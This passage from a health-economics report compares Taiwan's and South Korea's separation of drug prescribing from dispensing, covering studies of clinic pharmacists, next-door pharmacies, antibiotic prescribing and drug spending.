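where N is the number of patients and F the fixed cost of a pharmacy, including the pharmacist's salary, space and equipment. The bracket is the extra profit per patient from having the pharmacy. In it, π is the profit on each unit of a service, s the quantity supplied and w the amount of overtreatment. Service 1 is drugs and service 2 is everything else the doctor can order, such as tests. The last term is what the doctor would earn from tests alone without a pharmacy.

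Based on the fees above, a clinic that hired a pharmacist kept about NT$30 a visit that it would otherwise have lost. According to Chen, Gertler and Yang, pharmacists' average pay rose from US$625 a month in 1997 to US$1,870 in 2001, even though the number of licensed pharmacists grew from 23,892 to more than 40,000. To cover a pharmacist's salary, a clinic therefore needed roughly 650 visits a month in 1997 and roughly 1,950 in 2001. Space and equipment would raise both figures.

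Clinics behaved much as this predicts. The table gives the share that had an on-site pharmacist after the rule took effect:

| Visits a month | Taipei and Kaohsiung | Taichung and Chiayi |
|---|---|---|
| Under 400 | 10% | 3% |
| 400–799 | 39% | 32% |
| 800–1,199 | 64% | 56% |
| 1,200–1,599 | 82% | 70% |
| 1,600–1,999 | 88% | 92% |
| 2,000 or more | 95% | 92% |
| All clinics | 66% | 61% |

The rule therefore took dispensing away mainly from small clinics, and those with the most drug sales kept it.

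### Six cities before and after the rule

These figures come from the early evaluation, which researchers in Taipei and at Harvard published in 2003 with the head of the insurance bureau. Taiwan's health department paid for it. The researchers collected every claim for a clinic visit in six cities between December 1996 and June 1998, 55.23 million records in all. Four of the cities came under the rule in that time, and the other two, Hsinchu and Tainan, served as controls. For each pair of cities, the researchers compared December to February, just before the rule, with April to June, just after it.

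| | Visits with no prescription, before | After | Drug spending per visit, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Taipei and Kaohsiung, 1997** | | | | |
| Clinics without a pharmacist | 4.7% | 20.9% | US$3.21 | US$2.88 |
| Clinics with a pharmacist | 1.6% | 3.2% | US$3.34 | US$3.33 |
| Control cities | 2.7% | 3.8% | US$3.19 | US$3.24 |
| **Taichung and Chiayi, 1998** | | | | |
| Clinics without a pharmacist | 3.9% | 32.6% | US$3.44 | US$2.29 |
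| Clinics with a pharmacist | 1.8% | 3.4% | US$3.58 | US$3.68 |
| Control cities | 2.6% | 3.7% | US$3.31 | US$3.36 |

For Taipei and Kaohsiung, the difference-in-differences estimate for clinics without a pharmacist is

(2.88 − 3.21) − (3.24 − 3.19) = −0.33 − 0.05 = −0.38

This is a reduction of US$0.38 a visit, or about 12 per cent. In Taichung and Chiayi, the same calculation on unrounded figures gives a reduction of US$1.21, or about 36 per cent. In both pairs, any difference between clinics with a pharmacist and the controls could be due to chance.

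In Taipei and Kaohsiung, the whole saving came from patients who received no drugs. Among visits with a prescription, spending per visit rose from about US$3.37 to US$3.64. This fits the flat daily rate, which had rewarded clinics for giving medicine to everyone. A doctor who no longer earned anything from three days of cold medicine could leave it out.

The researchers suggest that Taichung and Chiayi responded more strongly because they had more general clinics, which may find it easier than specialist clinics to change what they prescribe. Officials may also have learned from the first two cities. The researchers could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

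### Why drug spending in whole cities hardly changed

On the researchers' monthly charts, the cities with the rule look almost the same as those without it. About 34 per cent of clinics in Taipei and Kaohsiung had no pharmacist, but most of them were small. If each clinic's monthly visits were at the midpoint of its size group, and clinics in the largest group had 2,500, those without a pharmacist handled only about a sixth of all visits. Saving US$0.38 on each of those visits would average 6 cents across all visits in the two cities, or 2 per cent of drug spending. In Taichung and Chiayi, clinics without a pharmacist handled about a fifth of visits, and the saving averaged about 25 cents across all visits, or 7 per cent of drug spending.

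The researchers also predicted the savings from a rule without the exemption. They multiplied the two estimates by 170 million visits a year and got US$64 million to US$206 million, or 3.5 to 12 per cent of outpatient drug spending. But 170 million is close to the total number of clinic visits in Taiwan, so the prediction seems to include savings that clinics without a pharmacist had already made. It also assumes that large clinics would react like small ones. When the researchers looked only at clinics with more than 800 visits a month, the effect was half as large in Taipei and Kaohsiung but the same size in Taichung and Chiayi.

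Three months is also a short time, and over nine months in Taipei and Kaohsiung the saving shrank from US$0.38 to US$0.29. The researchers wondered whether some doctors had started sending patients to particular pharmacies in return for payment.

### A much smaller estimate for the whole island

Chen, Gertler and Yang followed the reform for longer, using a random sample of claims from across Taiwan between 1997 and 2000. Their main analysis covered about 870,000 visits. They were interested partly because of a 1989 US law that forbids doctors to refer publicly insured patients to facilities they have a stake in, but exempts services inside the doctor's own practice.

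The comparison group was clinics in the same municipality that already had a pharmacist before the rule took effect. This is better than comparing different cities, because a local epidemic or a change in local health policy should affect both groups alike. The analysis also adjusted for each patient's age, sex and illness, and for lasting differences between doctors.

In clinics that never hired a pharmacist, the share of visits with a prescription fell by 2.1 percentage points, and spending on each visit with drugs fell by 4.9 per cent. Together, these changes lowered drug spending by 7.1 per cent. Clinics that hired a pharmacist after the rule showed no clear change.

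The paper's best-known figure, that doctors who owned pharmacies prescribed 7.6 per cent more, refers to the cost of the drugs, not their number. It describes the same difference as the 7.1 per cent fall, but as a percentage of the lower amount. Before the rule, drugs at these clinics cost NT$88.91 per visit in which any were prescribed. A 7.1 per cent fall reduces that to about NT$82.60, and NT$88.91 is 7.6 per cent more than NT$82.60.

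Few patients seem to have changed doctors to get medicine on the spot. Of 155,343 people who visited a clinic during the four years, only 347 moved from one without a pharmacy to one with a pharmacy. The researchers also tested their method on infants and elderly patients, whom the rule exempted. Prescriptions to these patients fell too, by 0.7 points, in the comparison that separates clinics by whether they hired a pharmacist. Either doctors carried their new habits over to exempt patients, or up to a third of the 2.1-point fall had some other cause.

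The published version, *Physician Ownership of Complementary Medical Services* (2016), puts the reduction in Taiwan's total drug spending at only 2.1 per cent. The figure comes from a 5.2 per cent fall in drug spending among all clinics that started without a pharmacist, including those that later hired one. These clinics treated about 40 per cent of patients, and 40 per cent of 5.2 is about 2.1.

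### Why the two studies differ so much

The six-city study found that the share of visits without a prescription rose by 15 and 28 percentage points more than in the control cities. Chen, Gertler and Yang found a change of about 2 points. They suggest that the results differ because their study covers a longer period and a wider area and adjusts for illness. But they say the six-city study covers nine months after the rule, although its main results cover three. They also treat its 12 per cent figure as a fall in spending per prescription, although it is an average over all visits.

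Neither a longer period nor better adjustments seem enough to explain a gap this wide. In Chen, Gertler and Yang's data, an average of 96 per cent of visits to clinics that started without a pharmacist ended with a prescription over the whole period. The figure could hardly be that high if a fifth to a third of patients at many of these clinics had stopped getting drugs. The two teams probably counted prescriptions differently. The six-city study sorted every visit into one of three groups: no prescription, drugs from the clinic, or drugs from a pharmacy. A visit may have been put in the first group if the patient never took the prescription to a pharmacy, which would make doctors appear to prescribe less often than they did.

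The estimate also depends heavily on the method. *Physician Ownership of Non-Physician Medical Services*, an earlier account of Chen's research, put the fall in drug spending at clinics without a pharmacist at close to 30 per cent. The later figure of 7.1 per cent is the best available because it covers more places and a longer period and uses a closer comparison, but its main component, the 4.9 per cent fall, has a margin of error of more than 4 points either way.

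The studies also differ on how many clinics had pharmacists beforehand. The six-city study reports almost none. In Chen, Gertler and Yang's table, 1,826 of 5,246 clinics (35 per cent) had one, but their introduction gives "more than half". Clinics with pharmacists accounted for 59 per cent of the visits in the table, so "more than half" may be the share of visits, mistakenly given as the share of clinics.

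Part of the remaining difference could be due to clinics that hired pharmacists before the rule reached their area. Huang found that 62 per cent of Taiwan's clinics already had an in-house pharmacy in January 1999, almost two years before the rollout ended. The two studies give similar final shares. According to Chen, Gertler and Yang, 35 per cent of clinics originally had a pharmacist, and 38 per cent of the other 65 per cent later hired one. That gives a total of about 60 per cent, close to the share in the six cities.

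### Did doctors order more tests instead?

The rule did not cover tests, so doctors who lost drug income could order more of them. Chen, Gertler and Yang conclude that they did, while the six-city study found no evidence of it, though the two findings disagree less than they seem to.

Chen, Gertler and Yang found that in clinics that never hired a pharmacist, the share of visits with a diagnostic test rose by half a percentage point, from about 3 per cent. An average test cost NT$229, so the extra tests added a little over NT$1 a visit, less than a fifth of the NT$6 saved on drugs. The six-city study could not have detected so small a change. NT$1 is about 3 US cents, and the study's estimates of extra spending on tests, US$0.53 and US$0.07 a visit, had a margin of error of more than US$1 either way. Doctors probably did order slightly more tests, but not nearly enough to replace what they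 had lost.

### Did the insurer save any money?

The higher fees cost the insurer more than the extra tests did. In clinics without a pharmacist, the six-city study found these changes in spending per visit, compared with the control cities:

| US$ per visit | Taipei and Kaohsiung | Taichung and Chiayi |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | −0.38 | −1.21 |
| Consultation fees | +0.28 | +0.35 |
| Dispensing fees | +0.11 | +0.07 |
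| Tests and treatment | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| Total | +0.55 | −0.72 |

Neither total is distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that higher fees offset the savings on drugs. That is true of Taipei and Kaohsiung, where fees rose by US$0.39 and drug spending fell by US$0.38. In Taichung and Chiayi, fees offset only about a third of the drug savings, and the data are too noisy to show whether the insurer saved the rest.

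Chen, Gertler and Yang are slightly more hopeful and report that total spending fell by 1.8 per cent at clinics that never hired a pharmacist. The published version gives a saving of 0.5 per cent on all primary care. But they find no change in payments for doctors' services, which is odd because the government had added NT$25 to a fee of about NT$250. Their total may leave out this compensation. If fees rose by as much as in the six cities, about NT$12 to NT$13 a visit, and drug spending fell by the NT$6 they estimate, the insurer paid more after the reform than before.

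According to the six-city study, the fee increase was a political choice, made because doctors would have resisted even harder without it. Drug spending in Taiwan as a whole kept rising despite the reform, by 13.5 per cent in 1998 and 11.5 per cent in 1999.

### Did patients benefit from getting their drugs at the clinic?

The best argument for the exemption is that patients may do better if they don't have to make a second trip and the pharmacist works close to the doctor. Before 1997, nurses usually handed out the drugs, so even a pharmacist employed by the doctor might have been an improvement.

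Chen, Gertler and Yang looked for such benefits in two ways. First, they measured the share of days in each quarter on which patients with diabetes or high blood pressure had medicine on hand. Before the rule, diabetics had it on 61 per cent of days and patients with high blood pressure on 57 per cent. Losing in-clinic dispensing lowered these shares by less than 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

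They then looked for emergency visits and hospital stays that better care might have prevented, within 30 days for respiratory infections and within 360 days for the two long-term illnesses. They found no clear difference between clinics that hired a pharmacist and those that did not.

The authors conclude that the exemption had no medical benefit to set against its cost, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the effect on prescribing. About 16 per cent of diabetics went to hospital within a year. Losing in-clinic dispensing raised that share by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of 6 points either way, so the exemption could easily have had a real benefit that the study could not detect. The study also cannot show that patients who received fewer drugs were just as healthy, and it did not measure prescribing errors, which a pharmacist's check is supposed to catch.

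### Next-door pharmacies

Doctors soon found that owning a separate pharmacy paid even better than hiring a pharmacist for the clinic. Taiwan's law requires a pharmacist to manage each pharmacy but, according to Chen, Chou and Hwang, does not require a pharmacist to own it. Some doctors therefore reportedly set up a pharmacy under the same roof as the clinic, with a separate entrance. Chen, Gertler and Yang write that the policy barred doctors from owning outside pharmacies. If so, the owners got around the ban by registering the business in the pharmacist's name. Japan's gate pharmacies similarly sit beside clinics and hospitals.

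At the 1997 rates, with the same three days of medicine as before, the doctor's income from the drugs and fees in each arrangement was:

- Independent pharmacy: NT$25 in compensation.
- On-site pharmacist: NT$45 in drug profit and NT$10 for dispensing, or NT$55.
- Next-door pharmacy owned by the doctor: NT$25 in compensation, NT$45 in drug profit and NT$20 for dispensing, or NT$90.

The doctor had to pay a pharmacist in the last two cases, and perhaps rent in the last. Still, the payments meant to reward doctors for giving up dispensing were worth most to those who, in effect, still dispensed. By 2006 the extra fees for a prescription filled outside the clinic came to US$1.50, more than a quarter of a consultation fee.

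Officials do not publish who owns a pharmacy, so Chen, Chou and Hwang looked for pharmacies that depended on a single clinic. They analysed 182 million prescriptions filled between 1996 and 2004. In 2004, 1,655 clinics each sent out more than 900 prescriptions a month, and 1,429 of them sent at least 99 per cent to the same pharmacy. These 1,429 clinics supplied three quarters of all prescriptions filled by outside pharmacies. In 811 cases, the pharmacy also got at least 99 per cent of its prescriptions from that clinic, up from 127 such pairs in 2000.

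A close pair like this does not prove that the doctor owned the pharmacy, since a small town may have only one of each and patients naturally go to the nearest pharmacy. But geography cannot explain why the number of pairs grew sixfold in four years. Chen, Chou and Hwang suggest that the fixed total budget the insurer introduced for clinics in 2001 put pressure on doctors' income and made next-door pharmacies more attractive.

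In 2006 the insurer cut the extra fees where a busy clinic and its main pharmacy each did at least 70 per cent of their prescription business with the other. The pharmacy could keep them only if its pharmacist swore before a notary to being the sole owner. Huang's monthly counts suggest that doctors switched back and forth between in-house and next-door pharmacies as the rules changed. The share of clinics with an in-house pharmacy fell from 69 per cent at the end of 2001 to just under 60 per cent in mid-2005, while next-door pharmacies multiplied. The in-house share rose again from 2006, reaching 65 per cent in 2010.

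### How many prescriptions leave the clinic?

The share of prescriptions that clinics sent to outside pharmacies grew quickly at first. The National Health Insurance Administration put it at 12 per cent in the first quarter of 2002 and 19 per cent in the second. It reached 33 per cent in 2004 and 35.5 per cent in early 2005 (National Health Insurance Administration, 2005). Many of these prescriptions must have gone to next-door pharmacies, so the share that reached an independent pharmacist was a good deal lower.

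The share of prescriptions that clinics sent out also varied widely by region. In 2004 clinics in the eastern region sent out 63 per cent, up from 5 per cent in early 2002. In the region around Kaohsiung, one of the first two cities to come under the rule, the share was 16 per cent. At hospitals, only 1.1 per cent of visits in 2004 led to a prescription that an outside pharmacy filled, by Chen, Chou and Hwang's count.

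Clinics with a pharmacist can choose which prescriptions to send out. Sher and Chen, two economists at National Sun Yat-sen University, studied these choices using clinic records from 2008 and 2010. They could not see what clinics paid for drugs, so they used the insurer's price cuts in the following year to estimate which drugs had wide margins. Doctors were less willing to release a prescription if its drugs later had larger price cuts, or if its total cost was high. Outside pharmacies therefore tend to get the prescriptions that would have earned the clinic the least.

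These release figures are too old to show how many prescriptions leave clinics and hospitals today. The number of clinics that still employ a pharmacist is a better guide. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics*, counted 6,020 in 2016, or 52 per cent of all clinics outside dentistry and Chinese medicine. The number was almost the same in 2010 (5,954). The 2016 percentage is lower than Huang's 65 per cent for 2010 because the later study counted more clinics in total, including specialties such as plastic surgery, where only 5 per cent had a pharmacist. In psychiatry, eye care and dermatology, about two thirds did.

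Clinics with four or more doctors were slightly less likely than small ones to employ a pharmacist, which reverses the pattern of the 1990s. Chen, Lee and colleagues suspect that some large clinics use next-door pharmacies instead. About a third of Taiwan's pharmacies were next-door pharmacies in 2006, and the number since then is unknown.

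## Did South Korea's ban on dispensing by doctors reduce the drugs prescribed?

From 1 July 2000, South Korean law banned outpatient pharmacies inside hospitals and clinics, so a clinic could not keep dispensing to outpatients by hiring a pharmacist, as most busy clinics did in Taiwan. Pharmacists lost the right to prescribe, and without a doctor's prescription they could sell only general products such as antacids and painkillers. Officials spent July explaining the rules and began enforcing them on 1 August.

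### Why the law went further than Taiwan's

The Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, a government research institute, evaluated the reform several times. According to its 2008 review, the government banned pharmacists from prescribing to stop people from taking antibiotics and other strong drugs without seeing a doctor. It banned doctors from dispensing so that pharmacists would check prescriptions and patients could see what they were taking. The institute argued that if clinics could still dispense, many patients would get their drugs there and no outsider would check the prescription.

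Earlier attempts had depended on the consent of doctors and pharmacists. A pilot scheme in Mokpo began in 1982 as voluntary separation, continued under a contract between the two professions, and ended in 1985 when they failed to renew it. In May 1999, their national associations agreed on a plan for every hospital and clinic, and parliament passed the law that December. Many doctors then turned against it and went on strike.

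The law also lets a pharmacist replace the prescribed product with one that the drug regulator recognizes as equivalent, but the pharmacist normally has to tell the doctor within a day. The doctor can rule out such a replacement by giving a clinical reason on the prescription. Any other replacement needs the doctor's consent beforehand.

The law did not keep pharmacies away from clinics. In the institute's first review, Cho and Lee (2001) report that in March 2001 pharmacies near large hospitals filled an average of 121.5 prescriptions a day, those near clinics 93.4 and neighbourhood pharmacies 23.5. Some pharmacies had suspiciously close ties to a doctor. Cho and Lee's warning signs include a pharmacy opened by the doctor's spouse and one that pays the doctor an inflated rent. The 2008 review says that only inspections can uncover such deals, so nobody knows how common they were.

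### What stayed outside the law

Doctors could still dispense to inpatients, emergency patients, transplant patients and people with certain conditions, including schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease, AIDS and severe disabilities.

The agreement of May 1999 included injections in the separation, but the government eventually gave in to doctors who wanted to keep selling them, as Kim and Ruger note. The exemption seems to have come in stages. In the first half of 2001, clinics supplied 1,028 injectable products themselves, among them cancer drugs and products that need refrigeration or protection from light. For other injections, patients apparently had to fetch the product from a pharmacy and bring it back to the clinic, and some complained.

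The law also exempts places without enough clinics or pharmacies. *Consumption of pharmaceutical drugs in exception region of separation for drug prescribing* (Yuk, Han and colleagues, 2015) lists islands and rural areas with no clinic, places where the clinic and the pharmacy are more than a kilometre apart, and some military and restricted development zones. Pharmacists there may still supply medicines without a doctor's prescription.

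### Antibiotics for viral and bacterial illness

The best-known study of the ban's effect on doctors is Park, Soumerai and colleagues (2005), *Antibiotic use following a Korean national policy to prohibit medication dispensing by physicians*. It covers 50,999 episodes of illness at 1,372 primary care clinics before and after the ban. Antibiotics treat bacterial infections but not viral ones, so the researchers analyzed the two separately.

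| Patients who received an antibiotic | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral illness | 80.8% | 72.8% | −8.0 points |
| Bacterial illness | 91.6% | 89.7% | −1.9 points |

The share of patients with viral illness who were prescribed antibiotics after the ban was 0.90 times the share before it. If doctors had been prescribing some antibiotics only for profit, they would have cut those first. Most of those prescriptions would have gone to patients with viruses, since patients with bacterial illness usually needed antibiotics regardless of who sold them.

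Bacterial illness is a useful comparison because the same clinics treated both kinds of patient. A general change, such as a new way of filling in claims, should have affected both. The larger fall exceeds the smaller by about 6 points, which such a change would not explain.

Comparing viral with bacterial illness is still weaker than comparing with the unaffected cities and clinics in Taiwan. Korean doctors also lost the profit on antibiotics for bacterial illness, and their prescribing for these patients may have changed little because more than nine in ten needed or expected the drug. The comparison also cannot rule out causes that applied mainly to viral illness. The government had justified the reform partly by citing antibiotic abuse, and the publicity may have made doctors more careful or patients less demanding. The diagnoses probably came from the doctors' own insurance claims, so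 a doctor who wanted to justify an antibiotic could record a bacterial illness. Patients who used to consult a pharmacist about a cold now had to see a doctor for anything stronger than an over-the-counter medicine, so the mix of patients at clinics changed somewhat.

Clinics also prescribed fewer different antibiotics and other drugs per episode, but Kim and Ruger note that these reductions were not obviously different for viral and bacterial illness. This result fits the profit explanation less well. Doctors may have been cutting all their prescriptions, whether or not patients needed the drugs.

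The fall was also modest. After the ban, nearly three quarters of patients with a viral illness still got an antibiotic, though they could expect no benefit from it.

### What the insurance claims show for the first year

Cho and Lee report a larger analysis of clinic claims. It too shows small reductions, except in the overall rate:

| Clinic claims that included an antibiotic | Before the ban | After the ban |
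|---|---|---|
| Common cold, adults | 72.5% | 65.4% |
| Common cold, children | 78.7% | 76.3% |
| Other upper respiratory infections, adults | 88.5% | 85.1% |
| Acute bronchitis, adults | 89.1% | 84.7% |
| All illnesses | 55.7% | 56.0% |

The antibiotic rate fell for each of these infections but stayed flat for all illnesses together, probably because the mix of patients changed. More people with infections may have come to clinics once pharmacists could no longer treat them, which could have offset the fall. Outpatient visits in 2001 were about 10 per cent above their earlier trend, according to the 2008 review.

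After adjusting for patients' age, sex and region, the institute found that the odds of getting an antibiotic were 0.90 times as high after the ban as before it. Odds are the number of patients who get the drug divided by the number who do not. A ratio of 0.90 would lower the rate from 55.7 per cent to about 53 per cent, an adjusted fall of less than 3 percentage points. Among claims with only one visit, the ratio was 0.99, and its difference from 1 could be due to chance.

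Government figures also differ on the size of the first-year fall, so no single figure for that year deserves much weight. In one series in the 2008 review, the share of clinic claims with an antibiotic fell from 59.0 per cent in March 2000 to 52.4 per cent in March 2001. In another, the share of prescriptions with an antibiotic fell from 54.7 per cent in May 2000 to 53.4 per cent in May 2001.

### Fewer injections, about as many drugs

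Tests that use actors avoid the problem that the patients themselves may have changed. In 2001, the civic group Health Solidarity (건강연대) sent people to clinics to complain of a mild cold, and Cho and Lee compare the results with those of a similar test by the YMCA in 1999, before the ban. The share of clinics that recommended an injection fell from 81.3 per cent to 51.0 per cent, but the average number of drugs on a prescription rose from 5.0 to 5.2. Of the 148 clinics that wrote a prescription in 2001, 65 per cent included an antibiotic and 92 per cent a drug for digestion.

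Insurance claims also show that injections fell more than antibiotics. The share of outpatient cases at clinics that involved an injection fell from 60.8 per cent in May 2000 to 45.9 per cent a year later. Among adults with a common cold and no second diagnosis, the share given an antibiotic by injection fell from 48.6 to 33.1 per cent.

The lost profit may explain part of the fall, and the extra trip to a pharmacy probably discouraged some patients. Changes in counting can also make the fall look larger than it was. The government's index of injections dropped by 24 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2001, but Cho and Lee attribute this to officials leaving out the 1,028 products that clinics supplied themselves. Doctors did not give injections only for profit. When the institute asked them why they gave injections, 43 per cent said that injections worked better than oral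 drugs and 23 per cent said that patients wanted them.

The number of different drugs per claim also fell slightly, from 6.09 before the ban to 5.80 after it, but the average prescription lengthened from 3.51 days to 4.73. A claim could cover several visits, and the average fell from 1.88 visits to 1.72. If every visit led to one prescription, the medicine supplied per claim rose by 23 per cent, from 6.6 days (1.88 × 3.51) to 8.1 (1.72 × 4.73). Cho and Lee attribute the longer prescriptions to people with chronic illnesses who had begun to get their drugs through the insurance, and partly to patients' requests. These patients may have needed the medicine, but the ban did not reduce the amount per claim.

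### More claims for ulcer drugs

Lee and Malone (2003), in *Comparison of peptic-ulcer drug use and expenditures before and after the implementation*, compared clinic claims for stomach-ulcer drugs in January and December 2000. The number of claims rose by 13.9 per cent, and spending nearly doubled, mostly because doctors chose more expensive products.

Claims for ulcer drugs could have risen even if doctors did not prescribe them to a larger share of their patients. Before the reform, some people bought these drugs from a pharmacist without a prescription, and those sales did not appear in the claims. By Cho and Lee's figures, visits to the average clinic also rose by 25 per cent, from 1,664 in May 2000 to 2,073 in May 2001. A study that starts from claims for one drug cannot distinguish an increase in patients from an increase in prescribing per patient, so Park and Soumerai's study, which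 starts from episodes of illness, is better suited to this question.

### Did antibiotic sales fall at all?

Drug companies' sales include what pharmacists used to sell on their own, so they can show the effect of both bans together. Cho and Lee collected sales from manufacturers and converted the quantities into the number of patients they could treat:

| Quarter | Patients that the antibiotics sold could treat (millions) | Value of sales (billion won) |
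|---|---|---|
| July–September 1999 | 226.8 | 64.4 |
| October–December 1999 | 318.6 | 71.0 |
| January–March 2000 | 215.7 | 64.9 |
| April–June 2000 | 192.5 | 65.7 |
| July–September 2000 (the ban begins) | 202.8 | 69.8 |
| October–December 2000 | 183.3 | 68.8 |
| January–March 2001 | 185.7 | 75.3 |
| April–June 2001 | 186.5 | 76.9 |
| July–September 2001 | 191.7 | 81.6 |

The size of the fall depends on the starting point. Quantities were 20 per cent lower in the first four quarters under the ban than in the four quarters before it, but much of that difference comes from a peak at the end of 1999 that Cho and Lee do not explain. From spring 2000 to spring 2001, quantities fell only 3 per cent. Sales had therefore dropped before the ban began and changed little in its first year.

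The 2008 review covers antibiotic sales up to 2003 by these 15 companies, which made about 60 per cent of the antibiotics sold in the country. By 2003, the quantity sold was 33 per cent lower than in the third quarter of 1999. The review's table appears to list the peak from the end of 1999 under the end of 2000, which makes it look as if antibiotic sales surged right after the ban.

Health ministry officials also estimated that the reform cut total antibiotic use by about 30 per cent. They said pharmacists had supplied 48.7 per cent of all antibiotics without a prescription, and only 35 per cent of these cases moved to doctors. If the patients who moved got as many antibiotics as before and the rest got none, total use would fall by 48.7 × 0.65, or 31.7 per cent. The official estimate is close to this, so it may have been calculated in this way rather than measured. It also attributes the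 whole reduction to the end of prescribing by pharmacists and none to changes in doctors' prescribing.

Pharmacists seem to have largely obeyed. When the actors asked 100 pharmacies for an antibiotic without a prescription, 5 sold one. Twenty-two asked about symptoms, and many offered a herbal product or a health food instead.

Others doubted that antibiotic use had fallen at all. Kim and Ruger cite the Korea Food and Drug Administration as reporting that production and imports of antibiotics rose steadily after the reform, but the figures they print cover only imports. The number of imported products containing antibiotics grew from 42 in 2000 to 80 in 2003, and their cost rose from 19.6 to 34.7 "billions" of US dollars. The unit must be millions, since the insurer spent only about 4 billion dollars on all drugs in 2001. More imported products at a higher total cost does not mean more doses.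 In Cho and Lee's figures, the value of antibiotic sales rose by 17 per cent between the spring of 2000 and the spring of 2001, while the quantity fell slightly.

Sales of steroids, which the government also thought people were misusing, fell much further. The quantity sold was 58 per cent lower in the year after the ban than in the year before. This decline had also begun before July 2000.

### Pharmacies that may still sell without a prescription

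The exempt areas might seem to offer the comparison group that the national reform lacked. Yuk and colleagues used data from 2011 to 2013 on 16,455 pharmacies with a single pharmacist, 309 of them in exempt areas. For each pharmacy, they calculated how much of its spending on drugs went to certain types:

| Average share of a pharmacy's drug purchases | Exempt areas | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Painkillers, fever and anti-inflammatory drugs | 15.2% | 9.3% |
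| Steroids | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Antibiotics | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Psychiatric drugs | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Exempt pharmacies still spent 3.2 percentage points more of their budget on painkillers and similar drugs, and 0.7 points more on steroids, after adjustment for the pharmacist and the region. The share spent on antibiotics did not differ notably, and the difference for psychiatric drugs could be due to chance.

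This mainly tests what pharmacists sell when they need no prescription, and it provides very little evidence about doctors who dispense. The steroid result supports the idea that the steep fall in steroid sales after 2000 came partly from the ban on prescribing by pharmacists. But shares can mislead, because exempt pharmacies bought only about a quarter as much medicine as the others. A small rural pharmacy that fills few prescriptions for expensive drugs will spend a larger share of its budget on painkillers even if it sells no more of them per customer. Half of the exempt pharmacists were 66 or older, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere, and their customers may well have been older too, with more joint pain.

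### Why the ban's own effect is hard to isolate

In November 1999, eight months before the ban, the government began reimbursing clinics only for what they had actually paid for a drug. On paper, this eliminated the profit on drugs while doctors were still dispensing them. If clinics reported their prices honestly, the ban had little profit left to remove, and we would expect prescribing to change only slightly. If they hid their discounts, as Kim and Ruger say many continued to do, the ban took away profit they were still making.

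The timing also matters for the baseline, because doctors may have cut back on drugs in the months after the price rule. A study that begins in early 2000, such as Lee and Malone's, would exclude that reduction, while one that begins in mid-1999 would include it in the estimated effect of the ban. The fall in antibiotic sales before July 2000 would fit an early response to the price rule, but sales had peaked oddly at the end of 1999, so the fall might only reflect buyers using up their stocks.

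The ban also took effect nationwide on one day, so researchers had no control region. Doctors' strikes disrupted care before and after the ban began. The 2008 review concludes that it is almost impossible to separate the reform's effect from those of later policies, an ageing population and a growing number of chronically ill patients.

The review also argues that nobody should have expected separation to change what doctors prescribe, because the law leaves that decision to them. This overlooks why reformers worried about dispensing doctors. Still, the review is right that stopping sales by pharmacists was a more direct way to reduce antibiotic use.

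The ban probably led doctors to prescribe somewhat fewer antibiotics for colds. Two sets of claims data support this, and in both the reductions were largest where antibiotics do the least good. It is unknown how much of the reduction came from doctors losing their profit on drugs.

### The later fall in antibiotics for colds

A much larger fall came later. *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* (2016) reports that primary care doctors prescribed antibiotics for 72.9 per cent of acute upper respiratory infections in 2002 and 42.7 per cent in 2013. The ban had already been in force for over a year by 2002, and the government was also using other measures, though people sometimes credit this fall to separation. From 2001, the agency that reviews insurance claims assessed how often each clinic and hospital prescribed antibiotics for these infections. On 9 February 2006, the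 government began publishing the rates so that patients could compare doctors.

The 2008 review gives rates for February to April of three years, all for acute upper respiratory infections:

| | 2000, before the ban | 2005, before publication | 2006, after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 62.7% | 64.2% | 51.7% |
| Small hospitals | 49.7% | 50.2% | 41.2% |
| General hospitals | 53.0% | 50.4% | 42.5% |
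| Large teaching hospitals | 46.4% | 46.0% | 37.7% |

By this measure, clinics prescribed antibiotics for colds slightly more often five years after the ban than before it. The rate then fell by 12.5 percentage points within a year of the government's decision to publish. These figures do not match the 72.9 per cent for 2002, so the two series must count cases differently and cannot be joined into a single trend. In both, however, the large fall came well after July 2000.

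It is also uncertain whether publishing doctors' prescribing rates reduces prescribing. HealthDay's *Public disclosure of antibiotic harms cuts prescription rates* (2014) describes a study of 938,118 people with these infections that links publication to less prescribing. *Temporal decrease in overall antibiotic consumption*, which covers all antibiotics from 2005 to 2009, reports only a temporary dip in 2006 and 2007 and casts doubt on publication as the cause. Doctors can also improve their published rate without changing the treatment, for example by recording bronchitis instead of a cold.

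Total antibiotic use remained high. According to the 2008 review, it was 23.0 standard daily doses per 1,000 people a day in 2003, the sixth highest of 16 countries. *Antibiotic use in South Korea from 2007 to 2014* gives 28 for 2012, when the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 18. The two figures may not be fully comparable, and the later study describes use as falling since 2000, but they hardly suggest a large decline.

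Song, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Patterns of Antibiotic Usage in Clinics and Pharmacy after Separation of Dispensary*, followed three clinics from 2000 to 2004. Antibiotics made up a shrinking share of prescriptions, but doctors used less penicillin and more of the drugs that kill a wider range of bacteria, which can encourage resistance in more species. Three clinics cannot represent the whole country, but *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea* found no significant national decrease in resistance between 2002 and 2013 in important bacteria such as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia.

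The fall in antibiotics for colds has also partly reversed. Clinics prescribed antibiotics for 44.9 per cent of acute upper respiratory infections in 2024, 4 percentage points more than in 2023, according to *ENT and pediatric departments prescribe the most drugs* (Lee, 2025). The 2024 rate was 7.2 per cent at large teaching hospitals and 45.2 per cent across all institutions.

The number of drugs per prescription has declined slowly, from 4.51 in early 2002 to 4.13 in early 2007 and 3.85 in 2024. For an acute upper respiratory infection, it was still 4.77.

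## Why did South Korea's drug spending rise after the ban?

South Korea's national health insurance spent 4.18 trillion won on drugs in 2001, the first full year of the ban, and 8.40 trillion in 2006. According to Kim and Ruger, this spending grew by 14 to 16 per cent every year and rose from 23.5 to 29.4 per cent of the insurer's outlays.

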